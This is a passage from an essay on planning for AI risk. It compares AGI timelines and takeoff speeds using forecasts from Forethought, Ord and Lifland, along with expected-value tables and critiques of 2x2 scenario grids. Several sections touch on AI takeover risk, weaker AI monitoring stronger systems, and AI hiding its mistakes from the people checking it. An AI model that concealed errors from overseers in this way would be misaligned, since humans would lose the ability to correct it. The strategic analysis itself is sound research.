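Some bargains are also possible only while nobody knows who will win. The US and China might each prefer a guaranteed 20% of the world's power and resources to a 20% chance of all of them. Once one country has superintelligence, it no longer has that reason to share. In this combination the opportunity would disappear very soon, so a simple commitment might be more realistic than a full treaty.

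Investments in today's leading AI companies should do best if timelines are short, but Forethought doubts that donors could usefully spend tens of billions of dollars before takeoff. There wouldn't be time to start organisations and train their staff. Donors who expect this combination have more reason to fund capable existing teams now than to hold their investments for larger profits.

### Short timeline, slow takeoff

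Suppose instead that the automated coder still arrives in 2028 but superintelligence takes until 2038. People have little time before takeoff but ten years during it, so some slow projects become worthwhile. Ord estimates that a new book takes about five years to have a real impact. He puts the chance of transformative AI arriving within five years at 20%, so he calculates that the book keeps 80% of the value it would otherwise have.

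That calculation treats the arrival of transformative AI as a deadline. A book begun in 2026 could start to have an impact in 2031, which would be seven years before superintelligence if takeoff is slow, but two years too late if it is fast. For projects that take about five years, the length of takeoff therefore matters as much as its starting date.

Today's leading companies would probably lead at first, but rivals would have time to catch up. Cotton-Barratt and Ord expect a slow takeoff to produce many powerful AI systems with different owners, partly because the first developer would probably license its technology. Ties to one company would then become less valuable during takeoff, and industry-wide rules more valuable. One commenter on *Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI* considered the early date an advantage because homes and armies would not yet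 depend so heavily on AI.

The public would see accidents and other warnings, though a series of small advances might never seem urgent. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* suggests agreeing in advance on a trigger that marks the start of an intelligence explosion, such as AI automating half the work of machine learning researchers. Governments could then prepare laws or emergency measures that take effect when the trigger is met.

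Shlegeris's advice for a slow takeoff fits this combination well. Companies would have the time and motive to fix problems that annoy customers, so safety researchers could concentrate on failures that become dangerous only in later systems.

Donors could do more here than in a fast takeoff. Forethought expects slower takeoffs to leave a long period when people can use human-level AI and reliably control it. A donor could pay for as many equally skilled copies as the budget allowed, without a long search for staff. To prepare, researchers could collect specialised data and write clearly defined questions, so that AI can help with important problems as soon as it is capable. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* argues that getting such help even a few months earlier might be enormously useful.

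### Long timeline, slow takeoff

If the automated coder arrived in 2045 and superintelligence in 2055, people would have plenty of time before and during takeoff. They would also have lived with capable AI for decades and seen many of its problems.

Today's relationships with AI companies would be worth much less. Forethought expects safety researchers to lose influence as the field becomes more crowded, governments take control of projects or the leading developers move to China. Building a safety research community in China becomes more valuable because it takes a long time and Chinese decisions are more likely to matter. Candidates for junior offices also have time to rise to more powerful ones.

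Long projects can grow a lot in twenty years. Ord recalls that when he met Allan Dafoe ten years earlier, he was unfamiliar with AI governance, the field Dafoe was trying to found. The field now has hundreds of practitioners. Giving What We Can, a charity Ord helped launch in 2009 to encourage donations to the world's poorest people, has since attracted more than 10,000 members.

Policy ideas also benefit from long thought. In *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong* (Wiblin, 2026), Ord gives the example of how the US and the Soviet Union reduced their bomber fleets. They cut the planes in half where the other side's spy planes could see them, so neither had to trust the other's claims. Researchers with twenty years to work on AI agreements might find similarly practical ways to check compliance.

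Technical work on current systems loses value if AI is very different by 2045. Other people will have had years to notice the risk, and Forethought thinks governments and donors are more likely to deal with it adequately without help from today's safety community. Both points favour founding fields and training people over fixing faults in today's models. There is still reason to start before 2040, because the people and organisations that will matter then may need a long time to develop.

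### Long timeline, fast takeoff

A late, fast takeoff gives people a lot of time to prepare but little indication of when they need to be ready. If the automated coder arrives in 2045 and superintelligence in 2046, most of the useful work has to happen before 2045. The same is true of the brain-like AI that Byrnes expects in 5 to 25 years.

Byrnes thinks tens of thousands of individuals and organisations around the world could train such an AI once the method was known. It would therefore be hard to predict who would be in charge, and governments would gain little from monitoring the largest data centres. Restricting small experiments and published research would be even harder. But if the first system needed a large company's chips, monitoring those data centres would be much more valuable. The right policy depends on how much hardware the breakthrough needs as well as how sudden it is.

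He wants researchers to develop alignment methods and safe ways of testing the new AI before that AI looks relevant. They could start by studying the brain. He doubts that the new AI could help much with alignment in time, because by then it would be easier to turn it into superintelligence than to solve alignment. A deliberate slowdown might gain months at best, and would require a secretive developer with a long lead.

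Shlegeris's advice for a fast takeoff applies here even if companies employ thousands of people to make language models safer, because their methods may not work on a different kind of AI. The few people studying that kind might still do most of the research that matters.

Keeping institutions ready for decades would be hard without regular warnings. Ord worries that people who warned about AI could lose credibility if many years pass without the changes they predicted. Supporters of long-term preparation therefore have a practical reason to give a range of dates instead of a single year.

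Donors also have less reason to save than with a slow takeoff. Suppose a fund grows by 5% a year, and each year there is a 6% chance that AGI arrives too suddenly for the donor to respond. Waiting a year lowers the amount the donor can expect to spend in time by about 1%, since 1.05 × 0.94 is 0.987. If takeoff were slow enough for the donor to notice and respond, waiting would raise that amount by 5%.

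### Forethought's estimates by date

To compare the dates, Forethought separates two kinds of benefit:

Takeover impact = reduction in takeover risk × value of the future without a takeover

Trajectory impact = increase in that value × chance of avoiding a takeover

An alignment technique would mainly have takeover impact, while better protection against human coups would mainly have trajectory impact, because it improves the future if AI doesn't take over.

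Two contributors estimated the value of the future without an AI takeover by multiplying the probabilities that humanity would avoid extreme concentration of power (fewer than 20 people controlling almost everything), avoid other catastrophes, give power to people with good enough values, and then avoid serious mistakes in reflecting on those values or reconciling them with other people's. They set the value at 1 if all four happened.

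| Date of full automation | First contributor | Second contributor |
|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 0.21 | 0.044 |
| 2035 | 0.27 | 0.068 |
| 2045 | 0.14 | 0.043 |

On these figures, the 2035 future is worth about 30–50% more than the 2027 one and 55–90% more than the 2045 one. The 2027 future is worth less mainly because a few people might seize power, and the 2045 future mainly because authoritarian governments, especially China's, would gain influence. The 0.14 seems to be a mistake, because the first contributor's four probabilities for 2045 multiply to about 0.16. Using 0.16, the 2035 future would be worth about 75% more than the 2045 one, instead of roughly 90%.

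Someone working on takeover risk therefore has more leverage in 2027 than in 2035 only if they can reduce the risk by 30–50% more. Forethought finds this plausible for experienced researchers and policymakers who can start immediately, but thinks donors should concentrate on dates closer to 2035. It tentatively recommends dates around 2045 for work on the trajectory, because it thinks people are more likely to have avoided a takeover by then.

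Priorities depend on each scenario's probability as well as its leverage. Suppose a researcher could reduce takeover risk by two percentage points in the 2027 scenario and one in the 2035 scenario. Preparing for 2027 has more leverage, since the future is only 1.3 to 1.5 times as valuable in the 2035 scenario. But if the researcher thinks the 2035 scenario is three times as likely, preparing for it has about twice the expected value.

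The estimates are fragile. The first contributor describes most of the inputs as guesses, and the second was particularly unsure about the last of the four probabilities. Forethought says doing the exercise on another day could easily have made the short-timeline future look best. The more useful point is that people who compare dates should consider how much they could reduce the risk and also how good the future would be if they succeeded.

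### If AGI comes late but suddenly

Forethought assumes that later AGI probably brings a slower takeoff, partly because both the timeline and the takeoff are long if every improvement is hard. It also expects AI to automate software research, the fastest feedback loop, before the slower loops of designing and producing chips, so an early intelligence explosion is more likely to run mainly on software. If AGI instead comes late because of a missing insight, both reasons are weak.

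A sudden takeoff would only slightly lower the value of the 2045 future. The first contributor estimates that China has a 50% chance of becoming dominant by then and the US has a 35% chance. Extreme concentration of power follows half of the time if China dominates and 7% of the time if the US does, so the total risk is about 27%. Suppose a sudden takeoff raises that 7% back to 22%, and there is a 95% chance that one of the two countries becomes dominant, with each equally likely. The total risk rises to about 34%, which lowers the value of the future by roughly a tenth. The effect is small because most of the original risk comes from Chinese dominance.

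The advice to donors changes more. Forethought expects medium and long timelines to offer a long period when donors can pay for human-level AI labour, but a sudden takeoff might remove it. Donors would still have years to build organisations and pay researchers beforehand, so focusing on later timelines could remain attractive, but they couldn't rely on being able to spend a lot usefully at the end.

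People working directly on takeover risk might have more leverage in a late, sudden takeoff than in a late, slow one. Governments and other donors would have less warning, so they would be less likely to solve the problem themselves. Weaker AI systems that people trust would also have less time to monitor and restrain stronger ones, which leaves more risk for early research to reduce.

If takeoff is sudden, the advantage of late dates for work on the trajectory could almost disappear. Suppose people have a 60% chance of avoiding a takeover in 2027, and an 85% chance in 2045 if takeoff is slow. A project that improves the future equally in both cases then has 42% more expected impact in 2045. If a sudden takeoff lowers the 2045 chance to 65%, the advantage shrinks to 8%. A project that achieved 10% less in 2045, perhaps because its supporters had lost influence over developers, would then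 be slightly more valuable in 2027.

These percentages are invented, but the same problem arises with any estimate that ties the chance of survival to takeoff speed. Before choosing what to work on, someone who expects AGI around 2045 has to decide whether progress will be hard throughout or depend on one breakthrough.

### Why correlation can change the choice of project

Separate forecasts of timelines and takeoff speed aren't enough to choose between projects. Suppose short and long timelines are equally likely, as are fast and slow takeoffs. Project A, perhaps a programme to write new laws after the first serious accidents, produces 10 units of benefit, but only if the timeline is short and takeoff is slow. Project B, perhaps an emergency plan for an AI company, produces 6 units, but only if the timeline is short and takeoff is fast.

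| Combination | Probability if independent | Probability if correlated | A pays | B pays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short timeline, slow takeoff | 0.25 | 0.1 | 10 | 0 |
| Short timeline, fast takeoff | 0.25 | 0.4 | 0 | 6 |
| Long timeline, slow takeoff | 0.25 | 0.4 | 0 | 0 |
| Long timeline, fast takeoff | 0.25 | 0.1 | 0 | 0 |

If timeline and speed are independent, project A is worth 2.5 on average and project B is worth 1.5. If they are correlated as in the table, A is worth 1.0 and B is worth 2.4. The better project changes from A to B even though the overall chances of a short timeline and of a fast takeoff are each 50% in both cases.

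The two projects are equally valuable when the probability of a short timeline with a fast takeoff is about 0.31. That corresponds to a correlation of 0.25, compared with 0.6 in the table, so a fairly weak correlation can change which project is more valuable. If short timelines instead made slow takeoffs more likely, A's advantage would grow.

Davidson's model and the AI Futures Model support a link between short timelines and fast takeoff, but they don't give a reliable estimate of its strength. Someone unsure about the correlation might prefer project C, which has a value of 4 if timelines are short, regardless of takeoff speed, and an expected value of 2.0 at any correlation. If the independent and correlated cases are equally likely, A has an expected value of 1.75 and B has 1.95, so C is the best choice, even though it is never the best when the correlation is known.

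### Work that pays in several combinations

Giving civil servants better access to AI is one practical equivalent of project C. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* observes that British and American officials who work on sensitive matters can't easily use the best AI models available to the public. Governments could change their purchasing and confidentiality rules and start training staff. In a fast takeoff, this would let officials get useful advice when they have very little time. In a slow one, they could gradually improve how they use AI.

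Decisions about how AI should behave also matter in every combination. A developer could make systems that refuse to help with a power grab and that don't just tell leaders what they want to hear. These choices could directly shape the first very capable AI if timelines are short, or set standards that later developers adopt if timelines are long. With long timelines, though, rules written for language models might need substantial changes for a new kind of AI.

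The value of training safety researchers depends only partly on when AGI arrives. Forethought points out that work aimed at short timelines also builds a research community, which can move to other problems if AGI comes later. Someone who learns to test current models might still be valuable in 2045, even if those tests are obsolete.

People can also leave some problems to later AI. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* gives the example of searching for new medicines by hand, which would soon seem insignificant if AI greatly sped up drug discovery. Early work matters most for problems that arrive before AI can help, opportunities that will close, and tasks that take years even with excellent advice. Choosing political leaders meets all three conditions, because an election or appointment may determine who controls AI during takeoff.

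### The case for specialising

A project that is useful in every combination may still achieve less than one designed for a single combination. Cotton-Barratt and Ord's argument about neglected work is a strong reason to specialise. If almost everyone prepares for a slow takeoff, or will do so once it starts, an additional researcher may do more by preparing for a fast one.

Priorities also depend on a person's skills. A policy expert with good contacts in today's AI companies can act quickly if timelines are short. A talented student may have little to offer in the next two years but could lead an organisation in fifteen. Ord thinks a person's best option is often several times better than their second best. He guesses that someone whose best option takes 5 to 10 years to produce results should still choose it about half the time after considering AI timelines.

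Suppose a five-year project is worth three times as much as the best immediate one, and has an 80% chance of finishing before transformative AI. Its expected value is 2.4 times that of the immediate project. If safety work is so neglected now that immediate work deserves double weight, the five-year project is still worth more, by 2.4 to 2, but it would be worth less if immediate work deserved triple weight.

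Someone who prepares for only one combination may pick the wrong one, but the community as a whole can reduce that risk by having different people prepare for different combinations. Ord recommends that governments, universities and civil society do more to prepare for early AI. He thinks people who already work on AI risk are hedging strongly against early AI, and may even be betting on it, though he says he can't see everything they are doing. A government choosing its next project may therefore have good reason to prepare for AGI in 2028, while a new donor to AI safety has good reason to fund work that matures in the 2030s.

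## What the two-by-two table leaves out

The two-by-two table of timelines and takeoff speeds usually doesn't help with planning, because people tend to disagree on where to draw its lines, and futures in the same cell tend to call for different preparation.

### How the lines decide the cell

In December 2025, Lifland's median date for the automated coder was mid-2032. According to the AI Futures Project, he gave a 30% chance that superintelligence would follow within a year and a 60% chance that it would follow within three. Take a future near the middle of that forecast, with an automated coder in mid-2032 and superintelligence two years later. Four reasonable pairs of definitions put it in four different cells:

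| "Short" means before | "Fast" means under | Cell |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 1 year | Long timeline, slow takeoff |
| 2030 | 3 years | Long timeline, fast takeoff |
| 2035 | 1 year | Short timeline, slow takeoff |
| 2035 | 3 years | Short timeline, fast takeoff |

Changing the milestone can move a future from one row to another, as an earlier example showed, and it can also change the column. Suppose that AI in that example can do a fifth of cognitive tasks in 2029 and all of them in 2033. Takeoff then lasts four years by Davidson's measure and two by Lifland's. If the line between fast and slow is three years, takeoff is slow by Davidson's measure and fast by Lifland's.

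The rows also cover very different spans of time. Lifland's 10th percentile for the automated coder was mid-2027 and his 90th was 2085. If planners divide the rows at his median, an automated coder in 2033 falls in the same row as one in 2085. One in early 2032 falls in the other row, although it would call for almost the same preparation as one in 2033.

### Equal cells and unequal probabilities

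The table leaves out how likely each combination is, and its equal boxes can suggest that each has a one-in-four chance. Under Lifland's forecast, the chance of a short timeline is 50% if "short" means before his median date, and the chance of a fast takeoff is 30% if "fast" means under a year. If date and speed are independent, the chance of a short timeline with a fast takeoff is 15%, and the chance of a short timeline with a slow takeoff is 35%.

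Timelines and takeoff speed may not be independent. Lifland's two forecasts are compatible with any chance from 0% to 30% of a short timeline with a fast takeoff. If that chance is 0%, a long timeline with a slow takeoff has a 20% chance, and if it is 30%, a long timeline with a slow takeoff has a 50% chance. Filling in the table therefore requires a third number for how timelines and takeoff speed are related, even for someone who accepts both forecasts.

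Moving a line in the table also changes the probabilities. In the *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), from the same group, one of the three forecasters gives a 60% chance of an automated coder by January 2030 and 80% by January 2035. The short-timelines row could therefore have a probability of 60% or 80% for the same forecaster, depending on which date is the cutoff.

### Takeoffs that change speed

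A single label for takeoff speed can't describe a takeoff that starts fast and then slows down. Trammell (2026) gives one possible reason for such a slowdown in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*. Extra researchers help only if someone can divide the work among them, coordinate it and combine the results. At any given time, a project can use only so many researchers well, and raising that limit is itself a research problem.

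Trammell distinguishes three cases after AI has automated research. If methods for dividing the work improve as quickly as the supply of research effort grows, progress accelerates as standard models predict. If these methods improve more slowly than research effort grows but faster than the technology itself, progress still accelerates, but less sharply. If they improve only enough to sustain ordinary exponential growth, automation may raise the growth rate without making it rise indefinitely.

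Trammell expects AI researchers to be much easier to coordinate than human ones, because copies can start with the same knowledge and share their records instantly. This could cause a large one-time jump in research speed, followed by slower gains once coordination again becomes the limit. He doesn't claim this will happen, and he notes that researchers have barely studied how quickly methods of coordination improve.

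A shortage of chips could cause a similar slowdown. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* describes a calculation in which labour and computing power are mild complements, with an elasticity of substitution of about 0.83. Even an unlimited supply of superintelligent researchers would then speed up software progress only about thirtyfold until developers obtained more computing power. In some of the AI Futures Project's simulations, the intelligence explosion stalls for this reason, and developers need more chips to reach superintelligence.

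Suppose that in two futures the automated coder arrives in January 2030 and superintelligence in January 2036. In the first, AI fully automates AI research by July 2030 and progress then slows. In the second, full automation takes until July 2035 and superintelligence follows six months later. Both takeoffs last six years, so both futures belong in the same cell of the table. But a plan to have automated researchers work on alignment would have five and a half years to succeed in the first future and six months in the second.

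### Variables that can matter more than either axis

Planners can also use a grid that doesn't have dates as an axis. *Advanced AI Possible Futures*, a set of scenarios from the European think tank Centre for Future Generations, sorts its scenarios by whether automated research makes AI progress fast or gradual, and by whether one actor or several competing ones lead its development. Planners can see from this grid who is in control, but not how soon they need to act.

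The difficulty of alignment can reverse the best decision within a cell. Suppose the automated coder arrives in 2028 and superintelligence in 2029, and today's safety methods keep working as AI becomes superhuman. The leading company can then let AI take over its research, while governments concentrate on preventing a small group from using the AI to seize power. Now suppose the dates are the same, but the methods fail once AI can hide its mistakes from the people checking its work. The company should then stop building more capable systems and refuse to let AI take over its research.

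Alignment difficulty can also reverse preferences about timelines. In Convergence Analysis' *Scenario planning for AI x-risk*, Katzke points out that someone who would otherwise prefer AGI in 20 years to AGI in five might prefer the earlier date if alignment is easy, because people would get the benefits sooner. Looking at timelines and alignment difficulty separately would miss this.

The number of leading developers creates a similar conflict. Suppose the automated coder arrives in 2028 and superintelligence in 2038, and one company is two years ahead of everyone else. People worried about safety should press it to pause alone, since it can spend months on safety work and still be ahead. If five companies are instead within two months of each other, a careful company that pauses alone may let a careless one take the lead. The same people should then urge the careful company to keep going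 until its rivals agree to pause too.

The Centre for Future Generations counts a developer as a clear front-runner if it leads by at least a year. Such a lead could leave more time for alignment and make it easier for a government to intervene. Who leads also matters, because a two-year lead does little for safety if the company doesn't intend to slow down. Takeoff speed is only a partial guide to who leads and by how much. CeSIA expects a fast takeoff to favour a single leader and a slow one to give rivals time to catch up, but treats these only as tendencies.

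Government involvement and public attention don't reliably follow from the pace of technology either. The *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* estimates that AI progress has moved at 70–90% of the pace in *AI 2027*. But the survey the forecasters chose to measure AI's public prominence showed no movement towards their prediction. They call this prediction their biggest error, though they think the survey may have been a poor choice, since AI seems more prominent than a year ago. They also saw no sign that China's government had merged the country's AI projects, as it does in the scenario.

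A slow takeoff doesn't guarantee clear public warnings. CSET's *When AI Builds AI*, a January 2026 report from a Georgetown University research centre, argues that existing evidence is too limited to measure or forecast the automation of AI research well. It may therefore be hard to detect an extreme intelligence explosion in advance, or to rule one out. Companies could spend years automating their research while outsiders saw only ordinary product releases.

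The lag between capability and impact can make this worse. On the fast view in Cotra's Planned Obsolescence post, AI's cognitive abilities would rise rapidly but smoothly from 2026 to 2029. A government that waited to see changes in factories or laboratories would miss most of that rise and have almost no time left to act.

### When plans change the odds

People often estimate the probability of each cell in the table and then choose the plan that does best on average. Katzke points out that one actor may be able to change what another has to take as given. The method works for someone who can't affect timelines or takeoff speed, such as a student choosing a degree, but it can mislead a government or a leading AI company, whose decisions change the probabilities.

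For a plan a, the right calculation is

V(a) = Σ P(c | a) · v(a, c)

where P(c | a) is the probability of cell c if the planner chooses a, and v(a, c) is how well the plan does in that cell.

Suppose a government is considering a limit on chip production. Without the limit, fast and slow takeoffs are equally likely, and the chance of avoiding disaster is 60% in a fast takeoff and 80% in a slow one, or 70% overall. The limit lowers both chances by two percentage points, perhaps because it worsens relations with other countries, but it also reduces the probability of a fast takeoff from 50% to 30%. If the government treats the original probabilities of fast and slow takeoff as fixed, the limit seems to lower the overall chance to 68%. If it uses the new probabilities, the limit raises the chance to 72%. The first calculation leaves out the policy's main benefit, which is to shift probability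 from the table's fast-takeoff column to its slow-takeoff column.

Forecasters have to specify which policies their dates assume. Kokotajlo, Lifland and their colleague had been unclear about this, and some of them had explicitly ignored possible government intervention. They now forecast what would happen if AI progressed as fast as is technically feasible, so their dates don't predict what would happen under a new law meant to slow AI down. Their updated model also simulates the leading company's training run, which lets them estimate the effects of policies that reduce computing power.

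Plans can also change the odds of a scenario by changing what other people do. If one company buys more chips because it expects a short timeline, its rivals may do the same, and together they make a short timeline more likely. A company that uses the table's short-timeline row only to ask how it would succeed there could overlook that its own plans make that scenario more likely.

### Alternatives and their costs

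A joint probability distribution gives a probability to every combination of date and speed, without dividing either into two categories. Planners can use it to find the probability of, for example, a takeoff that begins before 2031 and lasts less than six months. It also shows how strongly the forecaster thinks date and speed are related.

The drawback is that forecasters have to supply many uncertain inputs, such as the time-horizon setting that METR objected to in the original AI Futures Model. The updated model depends less on that setting because it also uses revenue and coding uplift (how much AI speeds up programmers) to forecast the date.

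Kokotajlo estimates that AI now doubles coding speed, an uplift of 2, and that an automated coder corresponds to an uplift of 20. He also estimates that the uplift minus one doubles every five months. On these estimates, it takes about 21 months to grow from 1 to 19. Requiring an uplift of 32 instead adds less than four months. But if the present uplift is only 1.2, the top of a range that METR found but considered too low, the automated coder arrives almost a year later.

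All three methods gave Kokotajlo nearly the same date, which made him more confident, but the forecasters admit they may have unconsciously chosen inputs that confirmed their views. Kokotajlo has also said he trusts the model less on takeoff speed than on timelines, so the relationship between the two is among the model's least reliable results.

Scenario sets can include more of the omitted variables. Martin and Eth (2021), in *Takeoff Speeds and Discontinuities*, separate four questions that people often combine under "fast takeoff". They summarise the views of Yudkowsky, Christiano, the economist Robin Hanson and a typical sceptic as follows:

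| | Yudkowsky | Christiano | Hanson | Sceptic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Will there be an intelligence explosion? | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Will AI jump in capability without improving itself? | Yes | No | No | No |
| How quickly will the economy double? | Ever faster, with no significant doublings in between | Ever faster, after complete doublings of about a year | Every few weeks or months | Every few years or longer |
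| Will many comparably powerful systems exist? | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Yudkowsky and Christiano both expect an intelligence explosion but disagree about whether one project will dominate. A table with only a fast and a slow column can't represent that disagreement. Martin and Eth also simplify, by assuming that capability and economic usefulness rise roughly together. In their own counterexample, a language model's test score rises from 99% to 99.9%, in line with the trend, but its usefulness jumps because it can now plan over a year instead of a day.

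The larger problem is that each added variable multiplies the number of combinations. Katzke describes a study of European competition law that examined its five variables separately because they produced 486 combinations. Another study had 14 variables and 15,116,544 combinations. It used a survey and a computer program to reduce them to four scenarios, which are only as reliable as the experts who answered the survey.

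The Centre for Future Generations, a think tank, started with 25 variables and kept nine, each with two possible values. From the resulting 512 combinations, it discarded those it judged inconsistent, implausible or irrelevant. For example, it excluded an AI arms race without automated AI research. It also excluded a world where powerful models are publicly available but nobody misuses them on a large scale, because this was less relevant to policy, not because it was unlikely. An outcome that appears in many of the final scenarios is therefore not necessarily probable.

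A detailed narrative covers fewer possibilities, but it can show how events might affect each other. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), an interview on an AI safety podcast, Lifland says that vague statements are more likely to be true, but a detailed story gives people specific hypotheses to examine. If a story has ten independent details, each 80% likely, the chance that all ten come true is about 11%.

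Narratives are also unusually easy to check as time passes, because they include intermediate events to compare with reality, which a four-way table lacks. Kokotajlo calculates that if events continue at 75% of the pace in *AI 2027*, the automated coder will arrive in mid-2027, and at 60% it will arrive in early 2028. But readers may remember a narrative as a prediction and prepare only for the threats it contains.

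Planners can also look for a plan that does tolerably well in every cell, like the third project compared earlier with two specialised ones. This doesn't require exact probabilities, but it may give up a lot of value. If one plan achieves 10 in three cells and nothing in the fourth, while another achieves 4 everywhere, the second is better on average only if the fourth cell has more than a 60% chance. The safer plan may still be right at lower odds if failure in the fourth cell means extinction and not just a wasted budget.

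Katzke doubts that many strategies will work in every scenario. If so, planners still need forecasts to judge which scenarios are more likely, but they know which questions to ask. For instance, if a plan fails only when several developers are about equally advanced, a forecast of how far ahead the leader will be is more useful than another estimate of when AGI will arrive.

### What the table is good for

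Planners outside AI have long used similar tables. *Scenario Building* recommends them for testing whether a policy would hold up in a range of circumstances. *Re-thinking the 2X2 scenario method* reports that researchers have called the method the standard approach to scenario planning, although practitioners interpret it in quite different ways. Its simplicity appeals to groups that have little time and no model to run.

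The table also helps people find out why they disagree. *Practicing the scenario-axes technique*, a study of professional futurists at a Dutch research institute, describes the axes as a way to align different views of how the future may unfold. When Altman called one cell the "safest quadrant," he similarly gave critics a specific claim to challenge.

A group will learn more from the table if each person first writes down their milestones, their dividing lines, the probability they give each cell and what they would do in it. Some disagreements about probability will turn out to be about definitions. People may find that they would do the same thing on both sides of a line, in which case a better forecast of that variable wouldn't change their decision.
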